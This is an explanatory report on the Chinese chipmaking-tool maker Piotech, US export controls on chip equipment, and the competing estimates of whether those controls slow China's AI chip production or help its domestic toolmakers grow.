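# Piotech and the debate over whether US chip-equipment controls slow China's AI compute

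## What Piotech makes, how US controls reach it, and what is in dispute

Piotech is a Chinese company that makes chipmaking tools, the machines factories use to turn silicon discs into chips. It is based in Shenyang, in north-east China, lists its shares in Shanghai, and files its accounts under its Chinese name, 拓荆科技 (Tuojing Technology). Most of its revenue comes from deposition tools, which lay thin films of material on the silicon. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department added Piotech to its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send it US goods and technology.

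Analysts, journalists and lawmakers now cite the growth of Piotech and other Chinese toolmakers, such as Naura and AMEC, on both sides of a debate over US controls on chipmaking tools. Some argue that the controls limit how many AI chips China can make, while others argue that they push Chinese chip factories to buy Chinese tools and so speed up the industry Washington wants to hold back.

### From bare wafer to chip

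A chip factory, or fab, builds chips on a silicon disc called a wafer by repeating a cycle of steps, dozens of times for an advanced chip. Deposition covers the wafer with a thin film. Lithography uses light to print a pattern on the film, and etching removes the parts the pattern leaves exposed. The remaining film forms one layer of transistors, insulation or wiring, and the next cycle adds another layer on top.

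Piotech's main product is a tool for plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition (PECVD). According to the company's annual report, 拓荆科技's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the tool heats the wafer to a set temperature, uses radio-frequency energy to form a plasma above it, and feeds in gases that react there and settle as a solid film. Ordinary chemical vapour deposition needs more heat, which can damage circuits already on the wafer. Piotech also sells tools for atomic layer deposition (ALD), which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and can coat the walls of a deep, narrow trench evenly. Its newer tools bond wafers or single chips on top of one another. Bonding may become important for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI processors need beside them, but a customer was still testing Piotech's chip-to-wafer bonder at the end of 2025.

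Piotech makes no lithography tools, and lithography is the step where Chinese toolmakers are weakest. Deposition can make up for some of that weakness, though a fab still needs a lithography tool. In multiple patterning, the fab uses that tool to print a coarse pattern, coats the pattern's edges with a very thin film, and then removes the pattern. The remaining film marks finer lines than the lithography tool could print. Piotech has an ALD tool suited to this work, but customers were still testing it at the end of 2025.

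Piotech's foreign competitors are Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Together they hold about 70 per cent of the world market for chemical vapour deposition, according to Gartner figures cited in a Piotech filing. The filing also gives a rough estimate of $9.3 billion for mainland China's deposition-tool market in 2025, which applies worldwide proportions to China. Piotech's tool sales are a little under a tenth of that estimate.

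### The company in figures

Piotech's revenue rose thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to Nikkei. The company's accounts show the later part of that rise. The latest figures for 2026 come from the third-quarter results, which 陈 (2026) reported for the National Business Daily in *公允价值变动收益16.37亿元，拓荆科技前三季度归母净利24.31亿元，同比增336.79%*.

| Billion yuan | Revenue | Net profit | Net profit without one-off items |
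|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.70 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 2024 | 4.10 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 2025 | 6.52 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| January to September 2026 | 5.22 | 2.43 | 0.93 |

In the last row, net profit is more than four times its level in the same months of 2025, but paper gains on shares and other financial assets supplied 1.64 billion yuan of it before tax. Revenue rose 24 per cent over the nine months, but growth slowed from the 57 per cent that 拓荆科技 (2026) reported for the first quarter to less than 2 per cent in the third. Piotech blames the mix of tools that customers accepted in that quarter. Gross margin rose from 33 to 42 per cent, after the margin on tools fell by seven points to 34 per cent in 2025.

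Piotech books revenue only after a customer has installed a tool, tested it on the production line and accepted it. Testing deposition tools takes a long time, so revenue in 2025 includes tools that Piotech built and shipped earlier. In 2025, the first full year after the Entity List decision, customers accepted 250 tools, a third more than in 2024, while Piotech built 316, which was 7.6 per cent fewer. Newer models hold more reaction chambers, so the number of tools built may understate output. Even so, the 59 per cent rise in revenue is weaker evidence that the listing did no harm than it appears.

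Piotech is also a small company with few customers. Naura took in 31.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to 证券时报's *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026), about six times Piotech's revenue. All of Piotech's 2025 revenue came from mainland China. Five customers accounted for 79 per cent of it, and one unnamed customer accounted for 53 per cent. Piotech says this customer was expanding production and had raised Piotech's share of its purchases. One fab's decision to build or pause can therefore change Piotech's overall growth rate.

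The Chinese state owns part of Piotech. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, was its largest shareholder in March 2026, with 16.5 per cent, according to *China chip toolmakers move to consolidate in self-reliance drive* (Liu, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. Two of Piotech's nine directors work for the firm that manages the Big Fund, and another is Yin Zhiyao, who runs AMEC. Government grants have become minor. Piotech booked 118 million yuan of them as one-off income in 2025, down from 329 million in 2023. Both private and state investors have bought its shares. In 2026 it sold new ones at 576.01 yuan each and raised 4.6 billion yuan, according to 拓荆科技's *关于使用自有资金支付募投项目所需资金并以募集资金等额置换的公告* (2026).

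In June 2026 Piotech announced a plan to buy control of Wuxi Shangji Semiconductor, a toolmaker founded in 2021. Wuxi Shangji makes etching tools and tools for physical vapour deposition, a method of depositing mostly metal films that Piotech's own tools don't offer. On 10 July the board approved terms under which Piotech would pay in shares and cash for 82.97 per cent of the company, held by 34 sellers, subject to a shareholder vote, according to 拓荆科技's *第二届董事会第二十七次会议决议公告* (2026). The purchase seems to have still been pending on 12 November, when a digest of brokers' research, 中财网's *拓荆科技订单高增 存储与先进逻辑设备共振* (2026), referred to it as a future event.

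### How the controls grew

Current US export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018. At first Washington targeted individual companies. The Commerce Department put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020. In 2020 it also wrote a foreign direct product rule for Huawei, extending US licensing requirements to goods made abroad with US technology.

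In October 2022 the US extended its controls from named buyers to all of China. Any fab in the country that made chips at an advanced node (for logic chips, 16/14 nanometres or smaller) now fell under licensing, even if its owner was not on a list. The rules also restricted help from US persons and the supply of parts for making chipmaking tools in China. Updates in October 2023 and April 2024 revised the definitions and widened the list of tools.

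The December 2024 package was the largest since then. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced new controls on HBM and on 24 types of chipmaking tools, including deposition tools, and the addition of 140 organisations to the Entity List. The package also included two new foreign direct product rules. One covers specified foreign-made tools bound for China, but Washington exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. The other covers specified foreign-made tools for buyers whose Entity List entry is marked "Footnote 5".

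The Bureau of Industry and Security's Federal Register notice, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), lists Piotech without Footnote 5, along with four subsidiaries that bear its name and Shanghai Yanquan Technology, which Piotech's annual report identifies as its wholly owned investment arm. The notice gives the footnote to sixteen organisations, nine new to the list and seven already on it, including SMIC. Exporters need a licence to supply Piotech or these affiliates with anything subject to US export rules, and Commerce reviews applications under a "presumption of denial". Commerce said it listed the group of companies that includes Piotech because they aid in making chips for military use.

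### Which controls bind Piotech

People often speak of "the controls" as one thing, but they act on Piotech in quite different ways.

Controls on tools sold to Chinese fabs restrict the fabs and their foreign suppliers. If anything, they help Piotech, because when Lam Research cannot deliver a deposition tool to an advanced fab, the fab has to go without, find another foreign seller, or try a Chinese machine. Read literally, the December 2024 rules also cover specified tools made outside the United States that contain any US-origin chip and are going to a Footnote 5 buyer. That could include a Piotech tool sold to SMIC, but the US government has little means of policing a sale between Shenyang and Shanghai.

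The limits on US persons affect Piotech more directly. Since October 2022, American citizens, residents and companies have needed a licence to support chip production at China's advanced fabs, even when the goods involved are not American. The December 2024 rule expanded these restrictions, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Press reports in 2022 identified US citizens among Piotech's senior staff, so the provision was a practical problem for the company. The biographies in its annual report show that much of its knowledge came through people with experience in the US. The chairman, for example, earned a doctorate in California and worked until 2014 for the American toolmaker Novellus and then for the US arm of Germany's Aixtron.

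The controls affect Piotech most directly through its purchases of the pumps, valves, power supplies and other parts from which it builds its tools. Materials made up 95 per cent of the cost of the tools it sold in 2025. Piotech still buys some parts abroad and lists a cutoff by foreign suppliers among its risks, though it describes its supply in 2025 as broadly stable. To reduce this risk, it buys key parts from several sources and is developing some of its own, in a programme with a planned budget of 702 million yuan. Naura, by contrast, told investors in October 2026 that shortages of certain parts and materials were putting pressure on deliveries. It did not attribute the shortages to export controls, and strong worldwide demand could also cause them.

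An American supplier needs a licence to sell Piotech even an ordinary valve. Because Piotech's listing lacks Footnote 5, a Japanese or Korean supplier of a similar valve generally does not need one, unless the valve contains enough American content to fall under US rules. The listing therefore cuts Piotech off from American parts but leaves much of the foreign supply open. How much the loss of American parts hurts Piotech depends on whether other countries make good enough substitutes.

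### Two aims that can come apart

When Commerce announced the December 2024 package, it named two primary objectives: "Slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI" and "Impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". Officials presented the two as parts of a single effort. Over a long enough period they may be, since a country that cannot build its own chipmaking tools needs foreign help to make AI chips.

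In the meantime, a policy can slow China's advanced AI while helping its toolmakers, or do the reverse. If the controls keep the best lithography tools and HBM out of China, its fabs might make few AI chips for years, while Piotech and Naura win the deposition and etching orders that American firms have had to give up. If Washington instead let foreign toolmakers sell freely, Chinese fabs would probably keep buying the machines they know, Piotech would struggle to get its own onto the production line, and China would have more AI chips sooner.

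The controls also differ in how well they serve the two aims. A ban on selling tools to fabs slows the fabs but shifts their orders to Chinese toolmakers. A ban on selling components to those toolmakers hinders them directly and affects AI chips only later, if fabs cannot get enough tools. Someone who quotes Piotech's revenue to show that "the controls have failed" has evidence only about whether they hold back Chinese toolmakers. To judge the effect on AI compute, they would have to trace the tools to a fab, then find out whether it works at an advanced node and whether it makes AI processors or phone chips there.

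### Three questions

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether the controls caused Chinese toolmakers to grow depends on how much they would have sold without the controls. Piotech's sales rose steeply in the years when Washington tightened its rules, but Chinese fabs were also expanding then, and the state was putting money into the industry.

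Growth at Chinese toolmakers such as Piotech may not lead to more AI chips, because deposition is only one of many steps in chipmaking and the scarcest input limits output. Even an accurate count of the AI chips made in China would understate the country's AI compute, the total computing power it has for training and running models, because China also uses imported and rented chips.

People who agree that the controls helped Piotech can still disagree about policy. They could favor relaxing the controls so that foreign firms win back the orders, or extending them to the components that Piotech still buys abroad.

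## Did the controls make Chinese toolmakers grow?

The argument that US controls have backfired has three premises: Chinese toolmakers have gained a larger share of what fabs in China spend on tools, fabs gave them that business because they feared losing access to American tools, and Chinese toolmakers would have gained less without the controls. Rising revenue at Piotech or Naura doesn't establish any of these, since a toolmaker can grow quickly just by keeping its share of a growing market.

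### How much share Chinese toolmakers have gained

Analysts broadly agree that the domestic share has risen but disagree about how large it is. In November 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published papers on both sides. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that the controls speed up the replacement of American tools. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen argues that China would have pursued this replacement anyway. For 2023, Allen puts the domestic share at 9.6 per cent and mentions an estimate of 15 per cent from the research firm Bernstein, while Reinsch and colleagues put it at 40 per cent.

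With gaps that wide, comparing one analyst's early figure with another's late one can produce almost any growth rate, so it is safer to follow a single source over time. *2026年度半导体设备行业策略* (周 and 李, 2026), a report for the broker Soochow Securities, estimates the share each year from the revenue of the main Chinese toolmakers and total equipment sales in China. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026) gives Bernstein's later figures. *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the market research firm Yole Group, gives a start and an end point. Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) includes a projection by the broker Huatai, and TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports figures from the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

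| Domestic share, per cent | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | | | 9.6 | | |
| Bernstein (Lin and colleagues from 2024) | | | 15 | 16 | 21 |
| Soochow (周 and 李) | 12 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 22 (forecast) |
| Yole Group | 8 | | | | 23 |
| Huatai, in Caixin | | | | | 23 (forecast) |
| Industry association, in TrendForce | | | | 25 | 35 |
| Reinsch and colleagues | | 21 | 40 | | |

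Analysts differ on what to count when calculating these shares. Some count only tools that process wafers, while others also include machines for testing and packaging finished chips. Leaving out purchases by foreign companies' fabs in China would raise the domestic share. The size of the whole market in 2025 is also uncertain. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) puts it at $46.7 billion, while Deloitte China puts it at $55.9 billion, according to Financial News (2026).

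Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) reports a Deutsche Bank forecast that Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research, a maker of cleaning tools, could together capture 25 to 30 per cent of a $28 billion market for wafer fabrication tools in 2026, or $7.0 billion to $8.4 billion. The same sales would be only 14 to 17 per cent of the $49.3 billion that the industry association SEMI (2026) counts as spending on all chip equipment in China in 2025, including test and packaging machines. Neither percentage is wrong, because the two totals cover different years and different equipment, but anyone who compared them directly would see a large gain in share where there was none.

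The highest estimate for 2025 is hard to reconcile with company accounts. Deloitte China also gives a domestic share of 35 per cent, which implies sales of about $19.6 billion in a market it puts at $55.9 billion. The 14 listed toolmakers that 周 and 李 follow, including Naura and Piotech, took in 64.8 billion yuan, or roughly $9 billion, in the first nine months of the year. Even a very strong final quarter would leave them several billion dollars short. Unlisted companies such as Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries may account for part of the difference, or the 35 per cent may be a share of the number of machines rather than of their value.

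The other four estimates for 2025 fall between 21 and 23 per cent, and that range is probably the better guide. The domestic share nearly doubled in four years on Soochow's figures and nearly tripled on Yole's. It is higher than average in deposition, Piotech's field, at 27 per cent according to Lin and colleagues and over 30 per cent according to Yole Group.

### Why fabs began to buy Chinese tools

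A fab that installs an unproven tool risks ruining wafers, and the lost chips can cost more than the cheaper tool saves. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that reluctant customers kept domestic toolmakers' share low through 2021, despite years of state support. They argue that the controls changed this by giving companies that might lose their foreign suppliers a reason to help domestic ones improve. They put the domestic share at 10 to 15 per cent before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. But the 2024 and 2025 figures match the industry association's, so the comparison probably overstates the increase.

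Most of the evidence from inside the industry comes from Reinsch and colleagues, who spoke to toolmakers. They call it "design-out" when Chinese fabs replace American tools with Chinese, Japanese or European ones. Several US toolmakers told them they had quickly lost market share to suppliers from third countries after the controls. One person described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American components from its supply chain and advertising the fact. The paper also quotes an investor in Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of flash memory, who said the company uses Chinese equipment if it can, then looks to countries other than the United States, and failing that develops the tool with a supplier.

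Companies also told Reinsch and colleagues that US toolmakers' sales in China, though often still rising, were well below what they would have been without design-out. This claim directly concerns what would have happened without the controls, but the companies gave no figures, and US toolmakers have an interest in looser rules. Reinsch and colleagues disclose that Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, another American toolmaker, paid for the paper. Shivakumar and colleagues at CSIS quote the same passage, so their paper adds no independent testimony on this point.

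Sales figures are better evidence. Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research in deposition and etching. Lin and colleagues found that its revenue in China grew by 25 per cent a year between 2018 and 2024, compared with 12 and 15 per cent for the two American firms. They conclude that fabs cared more about moving away from American suppliers than about buying from Chinese ones. If so, some of the business that American firms lost went to Japan rather than to Piotech or Naura.

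In 2025 the pattern reversed. Lam's revenue in China rose by 36 per cent while Tokyo Electron's fell by 20 per cent. Lin and colleagues think this was mainly because fabs for advanced logic chips accounted for more of the purchases. Lam has a higher share of that market, and the controls don't cover most etching tools of the kind it makes. Chinese fabs evidently still buy American tools that they want and can get, despite any fear of Washington.

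Customs data can understate China's purchases of American chip tools, because many of the machines now reach China through Singapore and Malaysia. China's direct imports of American tools fell by more than 34 per cent in 2025, to about $2 billion, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. But Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, an American maker of inspection tools, each earned over 30 per cent of their revenue in China in fiscal 2025.

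Fear of controls may also be influencing foreign chipmakers, who have no patriotic reason to buy Chinese tools. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating AMEC etching tools for their factories in China. Two of the people said testing began about two years earlier, when it was unclear whether Washington would keep letting the companies bring in American tools. Washington withdrew their standing permission in 2025 and replaced it with a licence for 2026. The sources said both companies worry that future rules could prevent them from having American machines they already own repaired.

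Samsung and SK Hynix both deny having tested AMEC tools for use in China, and the reported trials have not led to a decision on wider use. Price could also explain some of the interest, since Chinese tools can cost 20 to 30 per cent less than comparable foreign ones. If the reports are accurate, though, a company turned to a Chinese toolmaker because of possible future controls, which fits the argument that controls backfire.

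### Allen's reply

Allen argues that China set out to build this industry well before the controls. A government roadmap of September 2015 called for Chinese toolmakers to supply half the tools for 90 to 32 nanometre processes before 2020 and 30 per cent of those for 20 to 14 nanometres before 2025. It also called for domestic extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind, before 2030. AMEC received an investment from the state-backed Big Fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the country-wide controls.

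Allen also collected figures on research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew very fast before and after the US began to impose controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. The larger Soochow sample, which includes Piotech, shows a similar pattern. 周 and 李 found that revenue at the 14 companies in their sample grew by 48 per cent in 2021 and 51 per cent in 2022, then by 32 or 33 per cent in each of the next two years. Research spending grew fastest in 2021, at 66 per cent. Growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, and the 14 companies added 18 billion yuan of revenue in 2024, more than in any of the three years before. Still, growth did not speed up after the October 2022 rules, as it should have if the rules had set off a boom.

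Allen also compares chipmaking tools with industries that the US left alone. China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them without US export controls on that equipment. In electric cars, Tesla's Shanghai factory helped build up local suppliers that now also serve its Chinese competitors. Allen cautions against drawing firm conclusions from these cases, partly because chipmaking tools are far more complex than solar equipment. They show that China can replace foreign suppliers without export controls, but they don't show that controls make no difference. They also cast doubt on the idea that selling freely would have kept Chinese toolmakers small. Before October 2022, American toolmakers could help China's advanced fabs plan production lines, install machines and fix problems, and their suppliers could sell critical parts to Chinese toolmakers.

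Allen adds that China hasn't made the most progress where the controls are strictest. The clearest case is lithography, where China has had no access to the most advanced machines made by ASML, the dominant Dutch supplier. Chinese toolmakers still had under 5 per cent of the country's lithography market in 2025, according to Yole Group. This is evidence against a simple link between controls and substitution, but the US government also tends to restrict the tools that are hardest to copy, so one would expect slow progress on them anyway.

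### Fear of controls before 2022

Chinese companies already feared being cut off before 2022, which weakens Allen's before-and-after comparison. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Allen. In April 2018 the US restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and China's leaders treated it as a turning point. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company began a campaign to remove American suppliers. The campaign involved more than 800 people working full-time at YMTC and its suppliers, and included new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

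The boom of 2021 and 2022 therefore came before the country-wide rules but after the ZTE case and after Washington had put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List. In the series by 周 and 李, the domestic share moved between 12 and 14 per cent from 2017 to 2021, jumped to 19 per cent in 2022 and then barely moved for two years. The October 2022 rules can hardly explain that jump, because they came late in the year and, if other toolmakers book revenue as Piotech does, much of the jump came from machines that fabs had ordered earlier. The jump could be a delayed effect of the earlier US measures, or the result of state money and new fabs. The series has only one year of data from before the ZTE case, so it can't separate these explanations.

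The Big Fund dates from 2014 and the roadmap from 2015, yet the domestic share was no higher in 2021 than in 2017. This is evidence against crediting Beijing's ambitions with all of the toolmakers' growth.

Allen concedes that the controls made China's government and companies keener on local tools, but says that substitution "depends upon more than just desire". Toolmakers also need parts and expertise, and the 2022 rules made foreign help harder to get. This argument is strong for lithography, where Chinese toolmakers still can't make what fabs need, but weaker for deposition and etching, where they already had usable products and needed customers willing to try them. Caixin reports that YMTC's strategy now includes testing prototypes quickly for use on its production lines. Customers' greater desire for local tools could therefore speed up substitution considerably in deposition and etching.

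### Mandates, new fabs and stockpiles

Chinese fabs aren't entirely free to choose their tools. Some companies told Reinsch and colleagues that officials required Chinese customers to buy most of their tools from an approved "white list" of domestic companies. In *China advances in chip tool self-sufficiency but lithography still a ‘choke point’* (2024), Pan described an unwritten rule that Chinese tools should make up at least 70 per cent of production lines. TrendForce relays a report in which unnamed sources said that, by the end of 2025, the authorities required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. In Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026), a TrendForce analyst said that new fabs must meet a minimum domestic share before they receive construction licences.

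Beijing can't be enforcing all of these mandates strictly. In the year of the supposed 70 per cent rule, Bernstein estimated the domestic share at 16 per cent and Soochow at 20 per cent. But even partial enforcement would bring Piotech orders from fabs that would rather have bought American tools. The mandates continue the policy of 2015, but the controls make them easier to impose because fabs already worry about their foreign suppliers. Beijing could keep the mandates even if Washington relaxed its rules, so if the controls helped bring them about, lifting the controls might not undo that effect.

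The fab-building boom enlarged China's equipment market, but the bigger market by itself accounts for only about a sixth of the growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales from 2021 to 2025. Yole Group values the market at $30.0 billion in 2021 and $46.7 billion in 2025, and estimates that the domestic share rose from 8 to 23.2 per cent. Chinese toolmakers' sales therefore rose from about $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion. Had their share stayed at 8 per cent, they would have sold about $3.7 billion in 2025. A boom may also help a newcomer win share, because a fab can try an unfamiliar machine more safely on a new line than on one already in production.

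Stockpiling distorts the figures in the other direction. Fortune (2025) points out that fear of tighter rules first sent a great deal of money to foreign toolmakers, because Chinese fabs rushed to buy machines while they still could. According to Allen, the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less while they absorbed what they had. Heavy buying of foreign tools holds down the domestic share while it lasts, and the share rises when it stops, even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before.

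Lin and colleagues found that ASML's and KLA's revenue in China fell in 2025 after growing by about 30 per cent a year since 2018, which they see as a sign that fabs had bought tools before they needed them. Part of the rise in Bernstein's estimate from 16 to 21 per cent may therefore reflect fabs buying fewer foreign tools after stocking up. But Chinese toolmakers' deposition sales also rose by 67 per cent in 2025, which a pause in foreign purchases can't explain by itself.

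The evidence suggests that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers, mainly by giving fabs a reason to try domestic tools in steps such as deposition and etching. How much they helped is unknown, and none of the three CSIS papers estimates what the domestic share would be without the controls. Reinsch and colleagues suggest that the Commerce Department survey US toolmakers on, among other things, the share of Chinese tenders they win. The data would be more useful if they went back to before 2018.

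### What Piotech's results can show

Piotech's revenue has grown thirteenfold since 2020, which fits the backfire argument and Allen's account equally well. The company has also continued to receive state money. In September 2025, a fund under the third phase of the Big Fund agreed to invest up to 450 million yuan in Piotech's bonding subsidiary for a 12.7 per cent stake, 周 and 李 report.

The most telling figure comes from one customer, YMTC, where Piotech's share of the PECVD tools on flash-memory lines doubled from 15 to 30 per cent, according to a press report that TrendForce cites. YMTC had been trying to replace American suppliers since 2019, and after the October 2022 rules American toolmakers had to withdraw their US staff from its fabs, as American Affairs recounts. YMTC therefore had good reason to fear the controls, and it did turn to Piotech. But it might also have done so because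 Piotech's tools improved or cost less, or because officials expected it.

Piotech's results since December 2024 are harder to interpret, because the new limits on foreign tools may have brought it customers while the loss of American parts may have hurt its sales. Piotech still grew in 2025 despite the listing, but it might have grown faster otherwise. It lost a little ground to other Chinese deposition companies that year, which Lin and colleagues link to delays in booking revenue.

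The slowdown in 2026 is also weak evidence that the controls have begun to hurt Piotech, because the company depends on so few customers. Lower output or longer delivery times would be clearer signs of harm if Piotech traced them to parts it could no longer buy.

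## Does the growth of toolmakers mean more AI chips?

Even if the controls won Piotech orders, its tools gave China more AI chips only if fabs qualified them for an advanced node, finished more wafers with them, and got enough working chips from those wafers. Most AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### From a deposition tool to a finished processor

Fabs that make chips for cars and household appliances also need deposition tools, so a Piotech sale may add nothing to advanced production. If a sale does add to it, the extra chips arrive months later. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, Huawei's AI processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, needs about three months for similar processes.

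Many of the chips on a wafer don't work, and larger ones fail more often because they are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, if 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect density. Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, a wafer would yield roughly 14 working dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller. Huawei could therefore get many more working dies from each wafer without new deposition tools, though each smaller die would do less computing.

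A fab can finish only as many wafers as its most limited type of tool can handle. In an example with invented numbers, a fab's lithography tools can print 400,000 patterns a month and its deposition tools can lay 1.2 million films. If each wafer needs 40 patterns and 80 films, the lithography tools can handle 10,000 wafers a month and the deposition tools 15,000, so the fab finishes 10,000. Doubling the deposition tools would raise their capacity to 30,000 wafers, but the fab would still finish only 10,000, so the toolmaker's sales would grow without China getting any more chips.

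Memory can set the limit in the same way. If those 10,000 wafers carry 200,000 working AI chips and the designer can get HBM for 80,000, the other 120,000 stay in storage.

### Where Chinese toolmakers have gained

In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Chinese companies' share of the world market for deposition tools had risen from 2 to 7 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Their share for etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3 to almost 9 per cent. They gained eight percentage points in the polishing machines that flatten a wafer between layers, almost entirely through one company, Hwatsing. They gained almost nothing in lithography, where Dutch companies held 79 per cent of the market and Japanese companies 17. China's Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment had reached a 4 per cent share only in i-line tools, an old type that fabs use for mature chips.

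Piotech contributed a good deal to the deposition result, gaining four percentage points of the world market for chemical vapour deposition, nearly all of them in the last two years of the period. Naura gained two. But in atomic layer deposition (ALD), which matters most for the most advanced chips, all Chinese companies together had less than 1 per cent of the market.

CSET's figures are shares of world sales, which is why they are so much lower than estimates of the domestic share. They are based on revenues that toolmakers report to the research firm TechInsights, which supplements them with public information and modelling. The data don't show where a company sold its tools, and they leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. CSET also warns against using market share to judge specific capabilities. Piotech's four points could come from tools that run on 7-nanometre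 lines or from tools that run only on much older ones.

### Why weak lithography raises the need for deposition

The invented fab may be too simple, because China's weakness in lithography increases the need for deposition tools. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print very fine layers in a single pass, Chinese fabs rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and multiple patterning. They therefore need more deposition and etching per advanced wafer than fabs in Taiwan do.

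Suppose multiple patterning raises the invented fab's needs to 50 patterns and 160 films per wafer. Its lithography tools could then process 8,000 wafers a month, and its deposition tools only 7,500. Doubling the deposition tools would raise output in this case, but only by 500 wafers a month, or 7 per cent, before lithography became the limit again.

Chinese fabs have also stocked up on lithography machines. In 2024 they bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind below EUV, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House official's testimony to a House subcommittee. A fab with plenty of DUV machines and no access to American deposition tools could well find deposition scarcer than lithography. But Epoch AI expects the increasingly complex patterning DUV requires to slow production and raise its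 cost, and doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade.

Making HBM also requires deposition. A memory maker thins its chips, stacks them and connects them through vertical holes filled with metal. The trade publication AEI describes an Applied Materials tool that uses PECVD, Piotech's main process, to lay films around these connections. The films stabilise the thinned chips so a maker can stack 12 or 16 of them. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover the deposition tools that line and fill the holes but not most of the tools that bond the layers. A good Chinese deposition tool might therefore be worth more to a memory maker than to SMIC.

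### What is known about Piotech's tools

Piotech has reportedly gained share on YMTC's flash-memory lines, which is the best evidence that a leading Chinese chipmaker relies on it. But flash memory is for data storage and is a different product from HBM, the memory used with AI processors, so this gain doesn't connect Piotech to those processors.

The rest comes mainly from Piotech and from brokers. In its third-quarter report, which 陈 quotes, the company attributed its higher gross margin to stronger products for "advanced memory" and "advanced logic". Among them it lists a stack of alternating oxide and nitride films, which flash makers use, and ALD silicon dioxide films, which are common in multiple patterning. Yicai's *拓荆科技：持续深耕半导体薄膜沉积与三维集成核心装备领域* (2026) includes a November 2026 statement in which Piotech said that customers were still qualifying some processes on its deposition tools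 and using others at scale. Piotech doesn't name a customer or define "advanced" in either text.

A summary of broker research, 中财网's *拓荆科技先进制程量产突破 毛利率跃升驱动盈利爆发* (2026), puts Piotech's total shipments at more than 4,400 reaction chambers, for memory, logic, packaging and small displays. The total doesn't separate chambers in old fabs from those on 7-nanometre lines. Another 中财网 summary, *拓荆科技Q3盈利翻倍突破 新品放量打开三维集成新空间* (2026), reports that Piotech's newest wafer-to-wafer bonder has passed a customer's tests. The brokers expect HBM makers to adopt it but don't report that any has.

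Bonding could matter more later. Huawei plans to get around its lithography problem by stacking one layer of logic on another, which requires wafer bonders. It is starting with phone chips, and Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend built this way until 2030.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and estimates of its 2025 output differ fourfold. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* reports Bloomberg's figures for only one chip, the 910C. 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026) gives the market research firm IDC's count of shipments in China.

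| Ascend chips | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | at most 200,000 | |
| Press reports | about 250,000 | |
| Bloomberg, in RCR Wireless (910C only) | about 300,000 | 600,000 (plan) |
| Analysis cited by a House committee | 800,000 | about 300,000 if memory stays short |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC, in 凤凰网 (first half only) | over 300,000 | 572,000 |

Estimates differ partly because people count different things. A 910C contains two dies, so the 1.6 million dies that Bloomberg reported as Huawei's upper target for 2026 would make at most 800,000 such processors. That target also includes dies already in stock, as Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* explains.

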